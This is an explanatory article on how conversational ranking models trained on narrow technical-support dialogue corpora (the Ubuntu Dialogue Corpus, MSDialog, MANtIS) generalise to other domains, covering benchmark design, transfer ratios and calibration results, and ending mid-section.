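# How well conversational models trained on narrow-domain dialogue data generalise to other domains, and how benchmarks test this

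## What is a narrow-domain dialogue corpus, and what would it mean to generalise from one?

A dialogue corpus is a collection of recorded conversations that researchers use to train and test conversational software. In a narrow-domain corpus, the conversations come from one domain or a few, such as people asking for help with a single operating system. A model trained on such a corpus will learn a lot about that subject, and it may also learn something about conversation in general, such as when to ask a question back. If the test conversations come from the same domain, a good score could reflect either kind of learning. Researchers who study generalisation therefore look at how well the model performs on conversations from other domains compared with its own.

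Much of this research concerns information-seeking dialogue, in which one party seeks information with the other's help. The practical goal is usually conversational search, in which a person finds information through a multi-turn conversation where both sides can take the initiative. People might ask such a system about any subject, so a model that can only handle questions about computer faults would be of limited use.

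### Why early research relied on public logs

In 2015 engineers still built most practical dialogue systems largely by hand. Lowe, Pow and colleagues (2015) suspected in *The Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus* that a shortage of data was holding the field back. They attributed the rapid progress of neural networks in computer vision, speech recognition and machine translation to large public datasets, faster computers and better training methods. Dialogue researchers had few comparable datasets. The first three from the Dialog State Tracking Challenge, a series of competitions, covered bus, restaurant and tourist information and held 15,000, 3,000 and 2,265 dialogues respectively. Much larger collections from Twitter and the Chinese site Weibo existed, but Lowe, Pow and colleagues knew of none that had been released, and most exchanges in one Twitter collection were only two messages long.

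The size of a corpus matters more when its conversations are varied than when they are repetitive. Serban, Lowe and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*, imagined two equally large sets of calls about bus times. In one the operator improvises and chats, and in the other the operator reads from a script. A model would learn the scripted operator's job more easily, but it would sound pedantic and could not chat. The survey suggests that this may explain why a model that learned from a company's private technical-support chats gave visibly better replies than more complex models did on public Ubuntu chats, perhaps because the company's staff followed a script. Narrowness was therefore attractive in itself, and Lowe and colleagues listed a task-specific domain among the properties they wanted.

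Companies kept their support records private, and staging conversations, for instance by having a hidden person play the part of the machine, took a lot of time and money. Researchers therefore turned to logs of conversations that people had already held in public.

### Two technical-support corpora

Ubuntu is a version of the Linux operating system, and its users help one another in public chat rooms on a network called Internet Relay Chat. Lowe and colleagues extracted about 930,000 two-person dialogues from the logs of these rooms from 2004 to 2015. Because up to 20 conversations could be running in one room at once, their program separated them using the custom of starting a reply with the other person's username. It compared the first word of each message with a list of recent usernames, then looked back up to three minutes from the first reply to find the question it answered. It kept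 only dialogues of three turns or more.

Lowe and colleagues thought that simple rules might be good enough, since the dialogues had to be plausible but not exact. Kummerfeld, Athreya and colleagues (2018), in *A Large-Scale Corpus for Conversation Disentanglement*, later checked the extracted conversations against messages that annotators had linked by hand. Only 20% matched a real conversation or the beginning of one. Another 58% were missing messages, 3% contained messages from other conversations, and 19% had both faults. One likely reason is that only around 48% of messages in the channel name the person they address.

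Serban and colleagues pointed out that the corpus also has no labels showing whether the user's problem was solved, and that many of its technical words are too rare for a model to learn their meaning from the corpus alone. The right answer to a question can change when a new version of Ubuntu comes out. Despite these problems, *Enhancing Dialogue Systems with Discourse-Level Understanding Using Deep Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2025) still used the corpus as a test bed ten years after its release.

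MSDialog comes from Microsoft Community, a moderated web forum where Microsoft staff and experienced users answer questions about the company's products. In *Analyzing and Characterizing User Intent in Information-seeking Conversations*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2018) collected about 35,000 threads and treated each thread as a dialogue and each post as a turn. They paid crowd workers to label the purpose of each post in 2,199 of the dialogues, such as asking the original question, offering a potential answer or giving negative feedback. The labelled dialogues are tidier than the forum as a whole, because the researchers chose threads of three to ten turns in which the community had marked at least one answer as correct.

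The same paper compares the full corpora:

| | Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus | MSDialog |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogues | 930,000 | 35,000 |
| Utterances | 7,100,000 | 300,000 |
| Words | 100,000,000 | 24,000,000 |
| Average participants | 2 | 3.18 |
| Average turns per dialogue | 7.71 | 8.94 |
| Average words per utterance | 10.34 | 75.91 |

*User Intent Prediction in Information-seeking Conversations* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2019) acknowledges that MSDialog is limited by its narrow subject and forum style, but uses it because no other open dataset had such detailed labels. Both corpora also lack grounding, which means tying a reply to an identifiable source, such as a document, that supports it. A helper's advice may well be right, but the data give readers no source to check it against.

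### What counts as a domain

A domain here means a kind of conversation defined by its subject and, in practice, also by its source, style and task. The definition is broad because researchers in language processing use the word loosely. *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP* (2016) calls it "overloaded", since it can cover topic, genre, style, medium, purpose and even who the speakers are. *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) describes a domain by its source, topic and genre, with genre including style and level of formality. *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP* (2020) favours dropping the word and treating each corpus as a sample from a many-dimensional space of language varieties. In *Can Humans Identify Domains?* (2024), three annotators each assigned genres and topics to 9,100 sentences and reached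 little consensus.

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, describe a domain as a joint probability distribution P(X, Y) over inputs X and correct outputs Y. Two domains differ whenever their distributions differ, whatever the cause, so we can use this definition without settling which causes count.

Replacing one corpus with another usually changes the subject, vocabulary, style, turn length, platform and task all at once. The Ubuntu corpus and MSDialog share a broad subject but differ in most other respects. Ubuntu users type short live messages full of typos and abbreviations. MSDialog's forum users write posts about seven times as long, in fairly formal prose, and greetings and thanks were the most common label there but rare in the Ubuntu sample. Qu and colleagues trained a model on MSDialog and attributed its weaker performance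 on Ubuntu chat to the difference in style.

Qu and colleagues found much the same flow in both corpora, in which a question leads to a possible answer, then to further details and often to another answer. They took this as a sign that people ask and answer questions in similar ways whatever the medium. But both corpora are about computers, so the comparison cannot show whether the pattern holds for other subjects. And if a model trained on Ubuntu chat did badly on a travel forum, the cause could be the change of subject, the longer posts or the different platform.

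In an invented example, a traveller writes, "I have a 50-minute connection in Frankfurt. Is that long enough?" A model trained only on technical support dialogue replies, "Which router do you have, and have you tried restarting it?" Part of the problem is vocabulary, because "connection" in support chat nearly always means a network connection. The model has also picked up a habit from support staff, who often ask about the user's software version or computer before suggesting a fix. Qu and colleagues found such questions common enough in MSDialog to give them their own label, "Information Request". A good travel adviser might also ask something first, such as whether both flights are on one ticket. The model has learned to ask for missing details, but not which details matter when someone is changing flights.

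### Testing on a different domain

A model's training data comes from the source domain, and its test data comes from the target domain. In-domain testing uses new conversations from the source domain, while cross-domain testing uses conversations from a different domain. A test is zero-shot when the model has had no training examples from the target domain.

Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Fine-tuning a technical-support model on a few hundred travel conversations might help it a great deal with travel, but a test on travel would then no longer be zero-shot.

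### Response ranking and R10@1

Researchers also need a way to score replies, which is difficult because a conversation can reasonably continue in many ways. Lowe and colleagues considered counting the words that a model's reply shares with the real one, but a sensible reply may share none. Human judges would do better, but the team thought them too expensive to be practical. They settled on response ranking, in which the model picks the real reply from a list of candidates instead of writing its own.

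Suppose a user has written that an update stops at 85% and that the computer then restarts with the old version. The model receives this conversation and ten candidate replies: the helper's actual reply and nine from other conversations. It scores each candidate and ranks them by score. R10@1 is the share of conversations in which the model ranks the helper's reply first, so 600 successes in 1,000 conversations would give 0.6. Random guessing would give 0.1.

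The strongest of the 2015 models worked as follows. A neural network read the conversation one word at a time and turned it into a list of numbers, c. It did the same with a candidate reply to produce a second list, r. The model then estimated the probability that the two belonged together:

p = σ(cᵀMr + b)

Here σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training sets the matrix M and the number b, using equal numbers of true and random replies. In effect, M captures which kinds of reply go with which kinds of conversation. This model reached an R10@1 of 0.604 on Ubuntu chat, compared with 0.410 for a simple method based on shared words. But when Ubuntu chat is the only training data, there is no way to tell which pairings hold in any conversation and which hold only in Ubuntu chat.

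The measure counts only one reply as correct, even if another candidate would have served the user just as well. It also doesn't directly measure how well a model writes replies. Lowe and colleagues hypothesised that progress in ranking replies would eventually lead to progress in writing them.

### Why a low score on the target proves little

The difficulty of a ranking test depends heavily on where the wrong replies come from. *Response Ranking with Deep Matching Networks and External Knowledge* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2018) used ten candidate replies per case for both the Ubuntu and MSDialog corpora. The wrong replies for Ubuntu were chosen at random. Those for MSDialog were drawn from the 1,000 replies most similar to the true one, which made them much harder to rule out. BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, ranked the true reply first in 51.4% of the Ubuntu cases but only 26.3%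 of the MSDialog cases. This gap is probably largely due to how the wrong replies were chosen. It cannot be a failure of transfer, because BM25 had learned nothing from either corpus.

Calderon and colleagues distinguish two kinds of performance drop between domains. The source drop, which most studies report, is the in-domain score on the source minus the cross-domain score. The target drop is the score of a model trained on the target minus the cross-domain score. The two differ by the gap between the in-domain scores of the two domains. Across more than 14,000 domain shifts in seven language tasks, such as sentiment analysis and summarisation, they found that a move to a harder domain could often explain a large source drop. None of the tasks was dialogue, but both drops can be calculated the same way for dialogue models.

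We can also express the comparison with a target-trained model as a transfer ratio, which is a model's score on the target divided by the score of the same kind of model trained on the target. This ratio is not a standard measure, but it makes results from different tests easier to compare.

Suppose a model trained on technical support conversations scores 0.80 on technical support and 0.45 on both travel and cooking, so its source drop is 0.35 in each new domain. If a model trained on travel conversations scores 0.50 on travel, and one trained on cooking conversations scores 0.90 on cooking, then the support model's transfer ratio is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9 for travel and 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.5 for cooking. The support model does nearly as well as the specialist model on travel, but only half as well on cooking.

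Calculating the ratio requires enough training data from the target domain to build the second model. If that specialist is poorly trained, the ratio will make the model trained on another domain look good. Random guessing can also produce a ratio above zero. On the travel test, a model that guesses at random would score 0.1 and have a ratio of 0.2.

### The question in 2019

In *Introducing MANtIS*, Penha, Balan and Hauff (2019) compared existing datasets. The three largest were all technical and ungrounded, and two of them were the Ubuntu corpus and MSDialog. This led Penha and colleagues to ask "how generalizable are models trained on one or two particular domains?" They also state that domain-specific dialogue systems do not generalise to new information needs, but they give this as a reason for wanting a broader dataset, not as an experimental finding. They built MANtIS, which covers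 14 domains, partly so that researchers could study the question. To answer it with response ranking, a researcher would need to compare a model trained on another domain with one trained on the target domain, using the same test conversations and the same wrong replies.

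## How are dialogue corpora compared, and what does a broad one look like?

Size is the easiest way to compare corpora, but it is a poor guide to breadth. The Ubuntu corpus, for example, is very large but covers a single operating system. Penha and colleagues instead listed seven properties that a corpus for conversational search should have, checked existing datasets against the list, and built MANtIS to have all seven.

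### The seven requirements

The list comes partly from earlier theoretical work on what a search agent should be able to do, and partly from a simple model of a search conversation. In that model the agent has two jobs: helping the user work out and express what they need, and finding and presenting the relevant information. A suitable corpus has to contain examples of both, which leads to these requirements:

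- Multi-turn: each side speaks more than once. A single question and answer gives the helper no chance to work out what the user really wants.
- Information needs: the user wants to find something out, and a simple lookup would not be enough. This excludes small talk and tasks such as booking a table.
- Clarification questions: the helper sometimes asks a question back. Without examples of this, a model would only ever see users asking and helpers answering.
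- Multi-intent utterances: some messages do more than one thing, such as giving feedback and adding a detail. Penha and colleagues regard these as another sign that both sides are taking the initiative.
- Utterance labels: at least some messages have labels for their purpose, which gives a model something extra to learn from.
- Multi-domain: the conversations cover several subjects, because users will ask about many subjects and, in the researchers' view, a system built for one will not cope with others.
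- Grounded: the helper can point to the source of the information and explain the reasoning behind it. Earlier research had also found that dialogues improved when models could draw on source documents as well as past conversations.

### What the existing datasets lacked

Penha and colleagues applied the list to recent datasets of conversations between people, excluding small talk. They report twelve datasets in the text and thirteen in the table, none of which had all seven properties. The closest was SCS, a set of spoken conversations in which one volunteer had a search task and the other had the search engine. It lacked only grounding, but its 39 dialogues were far too few to train a model.

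The three largest datasets were the Ubuntu corpus, MSDialog and DSTC-7-SS, a competition dataset of 100,000 dialogues. All three came from technical forums or chat rooms. None had grounding, but MSDialog had the other five properties.

Broader datasets existed, but they had other limitations. *MANtIS* (Balan, 2019), the master's thesis that documents the project more fully, describes one of them, Wizard of Wikipedia, in which a curious learner chats with a partner who can look up Wikipedia articles. Its 22,311 dialogues cover 1,365 topics, but the learner starts without a clear information need. So in 2019, a researcher who wanted tens of thousands of real information-seeking conversations could only get ones that were nearly all about computers.

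### Building MANtIS from Stack Exchange

The data came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites that each cover one subject. In 2019 it had 175 sites and more than 20 million questions, all publicly available. The questions tend to be hard, since people usually post there after a web search has failed. Balan chose 14 sites for their variety, excluding any whose archive was smaller than 100 megabytes. Time and resources limited the number, because each additional site would have needed some labelling by hand.

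A question on Stack Exchange can attract several answers, and each answer has its own space for comments. Balan treated each of these spaces as a separate conversation between the person who asked and the person who answered. A conversation entered the dataset if it met six conditions:

1. Exactly two people took part.
2. Each of them wrote at least two messages.
3. At least one of the helper's messages contained a link.
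4. No user had marked the conversation as spam or offensive.
5. Nothing in the text showed that someone had edited it or declared it out of date.
6. If the person asking had the last word, that message was positive.

The first condition avoids the problem that Kummerfeld and colleagues found in the Ubuntu corpus, because a thread between only two people has no interleaved conversations to separate. The second excludes plain question answering. The fifth matters because users sometimes edit the solution into their original question. Only 4.77% of threads met all the conditions, which left 80,324 conversations.

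Checking the sixth condition by hand would have taken too long, so the team used VADER, a program that scores a text from -1 to 1 according to how negative or positive it is. They took 100 conversations from each site that ended with a message from the asker, and labelled each final message as positive or not. For each site, they found the score that best separated the two groups, and discarded every conversation whose final message scored below it.

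This filter makes the conversations look more successful than those on Stack Exchange as a whole. MANtIS gives a model few training examples of people giving up and leaving annoyed, although it includes some negative feedback earlier in conversations. The filter did not apply when the helper wrote the last message, so some of those conversations may have ended without a solution.

The third condition makes MANtIS grounded. To check whether links indicated grounding, the researchers opened those in 150 sampled conversations and found that 88% led to a document related to the answer. If the same rate held across the corpus, about 9,600 conversations would have no grounding. The check is also weaker than the definition of grounding requires, because a related document may not support what the helper wrote.

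Balan also tried to download the linked pages. Of the 197,293 links in helpers' messages, 58.8% yielded a document. About a third of the failed links led to images or PDF files, which his program could not read, and some of the others had probably gone dead. He retrieved at least one document for 74.36% of conversations, so roughly a quarter are ungrounded for a model that needs the source text.

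The last step was to label the purpose of messages. Crowd workers got fewer than half of the test examples right on average, so two expert annotators did the labelling. They labelled 6,701 messages from 1,356 conversations using nine labels adapted from the MSDialog scheme, and gave 21% of the messages more than one label. Both annotators labelled 151 of the messages, and their agreement on these was 0.71 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Balan considers this satisfactory, but agreement was measured on about 2% of the labelled messages.

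### The effective number of domains

MANtIS has 14 sites, but they differ greatly in size. Penha and colleagues give the number of dialogues from each, and the shares below follow from those counts:

| Site | Subject | Dialogues | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| askubuntu | Ubuntu | 17,755 | 22.1% |
| electronics | Electronics | 10,690 | 13.3% |
| gis | Mapping software and data | 9,095 | 11.3% |
| physics | Physics | 7,826 | 9.7% |
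| stats | Statistics | 7,676 | 9.6% |
| apple | Apple products | 5,645 | 7.0% |
| dba | Database administration | 5,197 | 6.5% |
| security | Information security | 3,752 | 4.7% |
| english | English language | 3,231 | 4.0% |
| gaming | Video games | 2,982 | 3.7% |
| scifi | Science fiction | 2,214 | 2.8% |
| diy | Home improvement | 1,528 | 1.9% |
| travel | Travel | 1,433 | 1.8% |
| worldbuilding | Designing fictional worlds | 1,300 | 1.6% |

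We can use these shares to calculate an effective number of domains, meaning the number of equally sized domains that would give the same degree of variety. The calculation does not appear in the paper. If pᵢ is the share of site i, the effective number is:

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + p₁₄²)

The sum in the denominator is the chance that two dialogues picked at random come from the same site. If the 14 sites had equal numbers of dialogues, the sum would be 1/14, or about 0.071, and N would be 14. For MANtIS the sum is about 0.114, so N is about 8.8. The Ubuntu site accounts for more than two fifths of the sum.

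However, the formula treats every pair of sites as equally different, even though Ubuntu is closer to Apple products than to travel. Six of the sites cover computing, electronics or mapping (askubuntu, electronics, gis, apple, dba and security), and together they hold 52,134 dialogues, or about 65% of the total. If we count these six as one technical domain and the other eight separately, the effective number falls to about 2.2.

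The number of domains depends on where we draw the boundaries, so neither figure is the correct one. Mapping might deserve its own domain, and some people would put physics with electronics. *Can Humans Identify Domains?* concludes that a continuous space may describe the variation between texts better than separate categories. If so, any count of domains depends partly on how finely we choose to divide them.

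A model's mistakes give some evidence of which sites are similar. In one of Balan's ranking tests, the wrong candidate replies could come from any of the 14 sites. When a deep matching network, a type of neural model, chose a wrong reply for an Ubuntu conversation, the reply often came from the Apple, database or mapping site. The model also confused physics with electronics. These mistakes suggest that it is reasonable to merge at least some of the technical sites, although larger sites would also account for more mistakes because they supply more of the candidates.

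MANtIS is much broader than the Ubuntu corpus, but technical conversations still dominate it. More than a fifth of its dialogues are about Ubuntu.

### One format for fourteen subjects

The 14 sites also share a platform, and people talk in similar ways across them. Penha and colleagues note differences, such as long messages about fictional worlds and longer exchanges about electronics. But 60% of the conversations have exactly four messages, the fewest the rules allow. The electronics site has the longest conversations, and even those average only 5.35 messages.

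Information-seeking conversations can differ greatly in the number and length of their messages. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Mixed Initiative in Information-Seeking Dialogues for Conversational Search* (2021) compares 16 dialogue datasets, including a sample of MANtIS and a private collection of 560 online chats with librarians. In both, people with real questions wrote to someone who might know the answer. The MANtIS conversations averaged four messages of 98 words each, while the library chats averaged 25 messages of 12 words. A model trained on MANtIS conversations about travel and physics might still have trouble with the many short messages of a library chat.

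A corpus can span several subjects and still contain one kind of conversation, as a small laboratory study shows. In *Investigating Conversational Search Behavior For Domain Exploration*, Schneider, Afzal and colleagues (2023) asked students to explore an unfamiliar spreadsheet by chatting with a partner who had it open. The spreadsheets covered geography, history, media, nutrition and sports. Across 26 sessions, the researchers found the same basic flow in all five subjects. The seeker asked what the data contained, the partner listed or described items, and the seeker asked for more detail.

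The conversations may have shared a common flow because the structure of an information-seeking conversation depends little on its subject, which would make transfer easier. But every pair also had the same task, the same kind of source and the same 15 minutes, and these conditions alone could have produced the common flow. The study cannot separate the two explanations because only the subject varied.

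The dialogues in MANtIS come from Stack Exchange, where moving from one site to another changes the subject but keeps the platform and its rules the same, unlike moving from Ubuntu chat to MSDialog. MANtIS is therefore well suited to studying the effect of subject, but it is a poor test of whether a model can handle other kinds of conversation.

### The trouble with ticks

Penha and colleagues compared the corpora in a table of ticks, which shows each property as either present or absent. MSDialog and MANtIS both have a tick for utterance labels, although annotators labelled about 6% of the dialogues in MSDialog and under 2% in MANtIS. SCS and MANtIS both have a tick for information needs, but the volunteers in SCS searched for things researchers had assigned them, while the Stack Exchange users in MANtIS wanted the answers for themselves.

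Clarification questions are another matter of degree. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Mixed Initiative in Information-Seeking Dialogues for Conversational Search* measures how evenly the two sides share the initiative. A program first marks each sentence that asks a question, makes a request or states a need. For each dialogue, the measure is then:

(A - S) / (A + S)

Here A is the number of such sentences from the helper and S the number from the seeker. The score runs from -1, when only the seeker takes the initiative, to 1, when only the helper does. A conversation with three questions from the seeker and one from the helper scores (1 - 3) / (1 + 3) = -0.5. In a separate analysis of how turns follow one another, the same paper places MANtIS among the datasets in which the seeker asks most of the questions and the helper mostly answers. MANtIS does contain clarification questions, but it gives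 a model trained on it far more examples of answering than of asking.

The program that marked the sentences was right for 92% of a hand-checked sample. But it scored only 0.17 out of 1 when the researchers compared its output with crowd workers' labels for MSDialog, against 0.8 for SCS. Much of the disagreement arose because the program counted requests for feedback in the helpers' messages as questions and the crowd workers did not. Labels in different corpora can therefore be based on different definitions of a question.

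Even deciding whether a corpus earns a tick can be a close call. The paper's table marks CoQA, a set of questions and answers about short passages, as grounded, but Balan, a co-author of the paper, lists a lack of grounding among CoQA's weaknesses. His thesis also describes Wizard of Wikipedia as grounded in one place and ungrounded in another. He credits MultiWOZ, a collection of staged conversations about booking and local services, with seven domains, but adds that all seven relate to travel. What counts as a domain also differs between corpora: Wizard of Wikipedia has 1,365 topics, MultiWOZ has seven services and MANtIS has 14 sites.

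### A later table, and the case for checklists

Four years later, Bernard and Balog (2023) compared datasets by different standards in *MG-ShopDial*. They wanted conversations that mix searching, asking factual questions and getting recommendations, as people do when they shop. Their table has a column for each of these goals and another for remarks that keep a conversation flowing without advancing its goal. It also lists each dataset's language, participants and domains.

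Naming the domains is more informative than a tick, because a reader can see that MultiWOZ covers restaurants, hotels, attractions, taxis, trains, hospitals and police, and decide whether that is broad enough. However, other entries are labelled only "open domain", and the table has no column for grounding. The new dataset, MG-ShopDial, consists of 64 conversations in which volunteers play shoppers and shop assistants. It has a tick for every goal, but its only domain is shopping, so it would not meet the multi-domain requirement of Penha and colleagues.

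In both tables, the only dataset with every tick is the one that the table's authors had just built. They chose the columns to describe a gap and then built a dataset to fill it, so a full row of ticks is evidence that a dataset suits its authors' purpose, not that it is better in general.

Checklists are still useful. According to *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP*, most work on adapting models to new domains had taken the source and target as given, with little interest in how they differ. With a checklist, researchers at least have to state which differences they care about, and others can dispute the entries. Filling one in also takes little work, because anyone can complete a row from a dataset's description, whereas measuring who takes the initiative requires a trained classifier and a good deal of checking.

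The seven requirements also exposed a gap in the largest datasets that would have remained even if the requirements had been measured by degree. They guided the construction of a dataset that researchers later used. *Designing and Diagnosing Models for Conversational Search and Recommendation*, a doctoral thesis by Penha (2023), relies on it throughout. The dataset's web page, *MANtIS*, provides code for extracting conversations from other Stack Exchange sites, so a researcher who finds the mix of sites too technical can change it.

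### The claim that nobody tested

The multi-domain requirement rests on the claim that domain-specific systems do not generalise. Penha and colleagues had the data to test this, but they split the conversations by age. They trained their models on the oldest 70%, tuned them on the next 15% and tested them on the newest 15%. All 14 sites contributed to both training and testing, so the test used new conversations about subjects already covered in training. Judging by the shares Balan reports, the six technical sites also supplied about two thirds of the cases in the response-ranking test, so a model could get a good average score while doing badly on travel.

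A direct test could compare a model trained on the Ubuntu site with one trained on the travel site, using travel conversations to test both, but there are practical obstacles. According to the *MANtIS* web page, the links to the ready-made sets of wrong replies are faulty, though users can sample new ones with code. The travel site also has only 1,433 dialogues, so a model trained on it might be too weak to give a fair transfer ratio.

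## What happens when a model trained on one corpus is tested on another?

In *On the Calibration and Uncertainty of Neural Learning to Rank Models*, Penha and Hauff (2021), who had also worked on MANtIS, trained a separate ranking model on each of three corpora (MANtIS, MSDialog and Ubuntu chat) and tested each model on all three. In one case, switching corpora did not hurt performance, but in another, the model did less than half as well as one trained on the target corpus.

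### Nine scores from three corpora

All three models started as copies of BERT, a 2018 language model already trained on a large amount of general English text. Penha and Hauff fine-tuned each copy on one corpus of support conversations. Each fine-tuned model takes a conversation and one candidate reply as a single text and estimates the probability that the reply is the real one.

Half of the training replies were real, and the rest were wrong replies selected by a BM25 keyword search so that they would not be too easy to rule out. The Ubuntu data came from a newer collection that uses Kummerfeld and colleagues' work on separating overlapping conversations and should have fewer extraction errors than the original corpus.

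The table gives R10@1, with the transfer ratio in brackets:

| Trained on | Tested on MANtIS | Tested on MSDialog | Tested on Ubuntu chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANtIS | 0.615 | 0.653 (1.00) | 0.422 (0.51) |
| MSDialog | 0.398 (0.65) | 0.652 | 0.495 (0.59) |
| Ubuntu chat | 0.349 (0.57) | 0.306 (0.47) | 0.834 |

For example, the Ubuntu model scores 0.306 on MSDialog, while the model trained on MSDialog scores 0.652, which gives a ratio of 0.47. Every score is well above the 0.1 expected from random guessing, so all three models had learned something that held outside their own corpus. But in five of the six cross-corpus tests, the model scored at least a third lower than the one trained on the target corpus.

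The highest score is the Ubuntu model's on its own corpus, and the two lowest are its scores on the other two corpora. Its fall from 0.834 on Ubuntu to 0.306 on MSDialog overstates the effect of changing corpus, because MSDialog is a harder test even for a model trained on it. Calderon and colleagues call this fall of 0.528 the source drop. The target drop, which is how far the Ubuntu model scores below the MSDialog model on MSDialog, is 0.346. The MANtIS model scored higher on MSDialog than on MANtIS, so its source drop is slightly negative, but it did no better on MSDialog than the model trained there.

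Transfer between two corpora can also depend on the direction. The model trained on MANtIS matched the one trained on MSDialog when both were tested on MSDialog, but the MSDialog model reached only 65% of the MANtIS model's score on MANtIS. The difference between the corpora is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain the gap by itself. The contents of the training data probably matter too, since MANtIS includes many conversations about computer problems, while MSDialog has none about physics or travel.

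### Why did the MANtIS model do so well on MSDialog?

One explanation is that training on 14 subjects might teach a model to rely on signs of a good reply that hold in any subject, as Penha and colleagues hoped a multi-domain corpus would.

Size could also explain the result. MANtIS has 1.3 million conversation-reply pairs, compared with 246,000 for MSDialog and 184,000 for the Ubuntu collection. These counts are only a rough guide to how much real conversation each corpus holds, because the MANtIS figure seems to include wrong replies. MANtIS has 118,349 points at which a model must choose a reply, and one real and ten wrong replies at each point make about 1.3 million pairs.

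Or the two corpora may be so alike that MSDialog is hardly a new domain for a model trained on MANtIS. Both come from web forums where people write fairly long posts, and about two thirds of MANtIS is technical.

On Ubuntu chat, the MANtIS model scored 0.422 and the MSDialog model 0.495, even though MANtIS is broader, has about five times as many pairs and contains 17,755 dialogues about Ubuntu. These advantages did not make up for the move from forum posts to live chat. If breadth or size were enough, the MANtIS model should have beaten the MSDialog model here as well, so resemblance is the most plausible of these explanations for the perfect transfer to MSDialog.

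That doesn't explain why the model trained on MSDialog, which is also a forum, did better on chat than the MANtIS model. The reason may be that MSDialog is entirely product support, as Ubuntu chat largely is, while much of MANtIS covers other topics. The table also gives only one score for each combination, so it doesn't show how much the scores would vary if the models were retrained.

Penha and Hauff trained on whole corpora, so breadth, size and resemblance to the test corpus changed together. A researcher could separate breadth from size by training two models on equal numbers of MANtIS dialogues, one using only the Ubuntu site and the other using all 14 sites.

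### A second attempt in 2023

In *On the Calibration and Uncertainty with Pólya-Gamma Augmentation for Dialog Retrieval Models* (2023), Ye, Si and colleagues repeated part of the experiment while testing a new method. They fine-tuned BERT separately on MSDialog and MANtIS, tested each model on both corpora, and averaged the results over five training runs.

This time, the MANtIS model did not transfer perfectly to MSDialog. It scored 0.424 there, against 0.658 for the MSDialog model, a ratio of 0.64. The spread between runs was 0.047, so chance variation in training is unlikely to explain the difference between 0.424 and the 2021 score of 0.653. Transfer in the other direction had changed little. The MSDialog model scored 0.378 on MANtIS, against 0.556 for the MANtIS model, a ratio of 0.68, compared with 0.65 in 2021.

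Both teams used the same version of BERT and the same two corpora. One clear difference is that Ye and colleagues trained their models with random wrong replies. In a corpus of 14 subjects, these would mostly be off topic and so easy to reject. A model could do well in training by checking whether a reply is about the right subject, which would help little in choosing between similar answers about Windows. The paper did not test this explanation, and the teams' training settings also differed in other ways.

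The corpus did not become any narrower between 2021 and 2023, yet the transfer ratio fell from 1.00 to 0.64. Whatever the cause, a broad training corpus does not guarantee good transfer, even to another technical forum. The ratio depends on the model and training method as much as on the two corpora.

### Does a model's confidence hold up in a new domain?

A ranking model gives each reply a probability of being right, which a conversational search system could use to decide whether to answer or ask the user for more detail. For this to work, the probabilities have to be calibrated. If a model gives a large number of replies a probability of about 0.7, about 70% of them should be right.

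Penha and Hauff measured this with the empirical calibration error, or ECE. They sorted the model's predictions by probability, divided them into ten buckets, and calculated:

ECE = Σᵢ (|Bᵢ| / n) × | avg(Bᵢ) − rel(Bᵢ) / |Bᵢ| |

Here n is the total number of predictions, |Bᵢ| is the number in bucket i, avg(Bᵢ) is the average probability in that bucket, and rel(Bᵢ) is the number of replies in it that were right. The formula averages the gap between the predicted and actual share of right replies across buckets, giving more weight to buckets with more predictions.

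Suppose a model makes 100 predictions, grouped into two buckets. The first has 60 replies with an average probability of 0.9, of which 48 (80%) are right, so the average probability is 0.10 too high. The second has 40 replies with an average probability of 0.2, of which 10 (25%) are right, so the average is 0.05 too low. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by the bucket's share of the predictions, giving 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

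In the 2021 experiment, the three in-domain errors were 0.003, 0.006 and 0.002, averaging 0.0037. The paper's text gives the average as 0.036, which must be a slip because it does not match the table. The six cross-domain errors ranged from 0.009 to 0.028 and averaged 0.0167. Penha and Hauff report that the error was 4.6 times as high across domains. It was also higher when they changed how the wrong replies were chosen.

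An average error of 0.0167 is still less than two percentage points, but the test used equal numbers of right and wrong replies, which makes a low error easier to achieve. On this test, a model that gave every reply a probability of 0.5 would have an ECE of zero, though it could not tell right replies from wrong ones. A real system would have to consider many wrong replies for each right one, and Penha and Hauff found that calibration got worse as they added wrong replies to the test.

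Ye and colleagues found far larger errors. Their BERT model had an ECE of 0.343 when trained on MSDialog and tested on MANtIS, and 0.514 the other way round. The two papers' figures are not directly comparable, because the models had learned from different kinds of wrong reply. But an error of 0.514 means the stated probabilities were off by about half the scale, which would make them useless for deciding when to answer.

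Both teams tried to reduce the calibration error. Penha and Hauff trained several copies of a model and averaged their predictions. This cut the error by 14% on average over all their test conditions, but increased it by about a quarter when a model trained on MSDialog was tested on either of the other corpora. Ye and colleagues replaced BERT's final layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that should become less confident as inputs get further from the training data. This reduced the two cross-domain calibration errors to 0.101 and 0.091. It also raised the score for finding the right reply from 0.378 to 0.530 when the model was trained on MSDialog and tested on MANtIS, but lowered it from 0.424 to 0.330 in the other direction.

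A model's uncertainty can be useful even when its probabilities are inaccurate. In another experiment, Penha and Hauff removed the right reply from half of the candidate lists and trained a simple classifier to detect when it was missing. They ran the ranking model repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off, and measured how much its probabilities varied. For the model trained on Ubuntu chat and tested on MSDialog, using this variation as well as the average probabilities raised the classifier's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, from 0.523 to 0.757. The gain was smaller for the model trained on MSDialog and tested on Ubuntu chat, from 0.596 to 0.655. The classifier needed labelled examples of missing replies, so a system in a completely new domain could not use this method straight away.

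### Recognising what a message is for

Ranking replies well requires some knowledge of the subject. Labelling a message as a question or an answer should require less, so we might expect it to transfer better.

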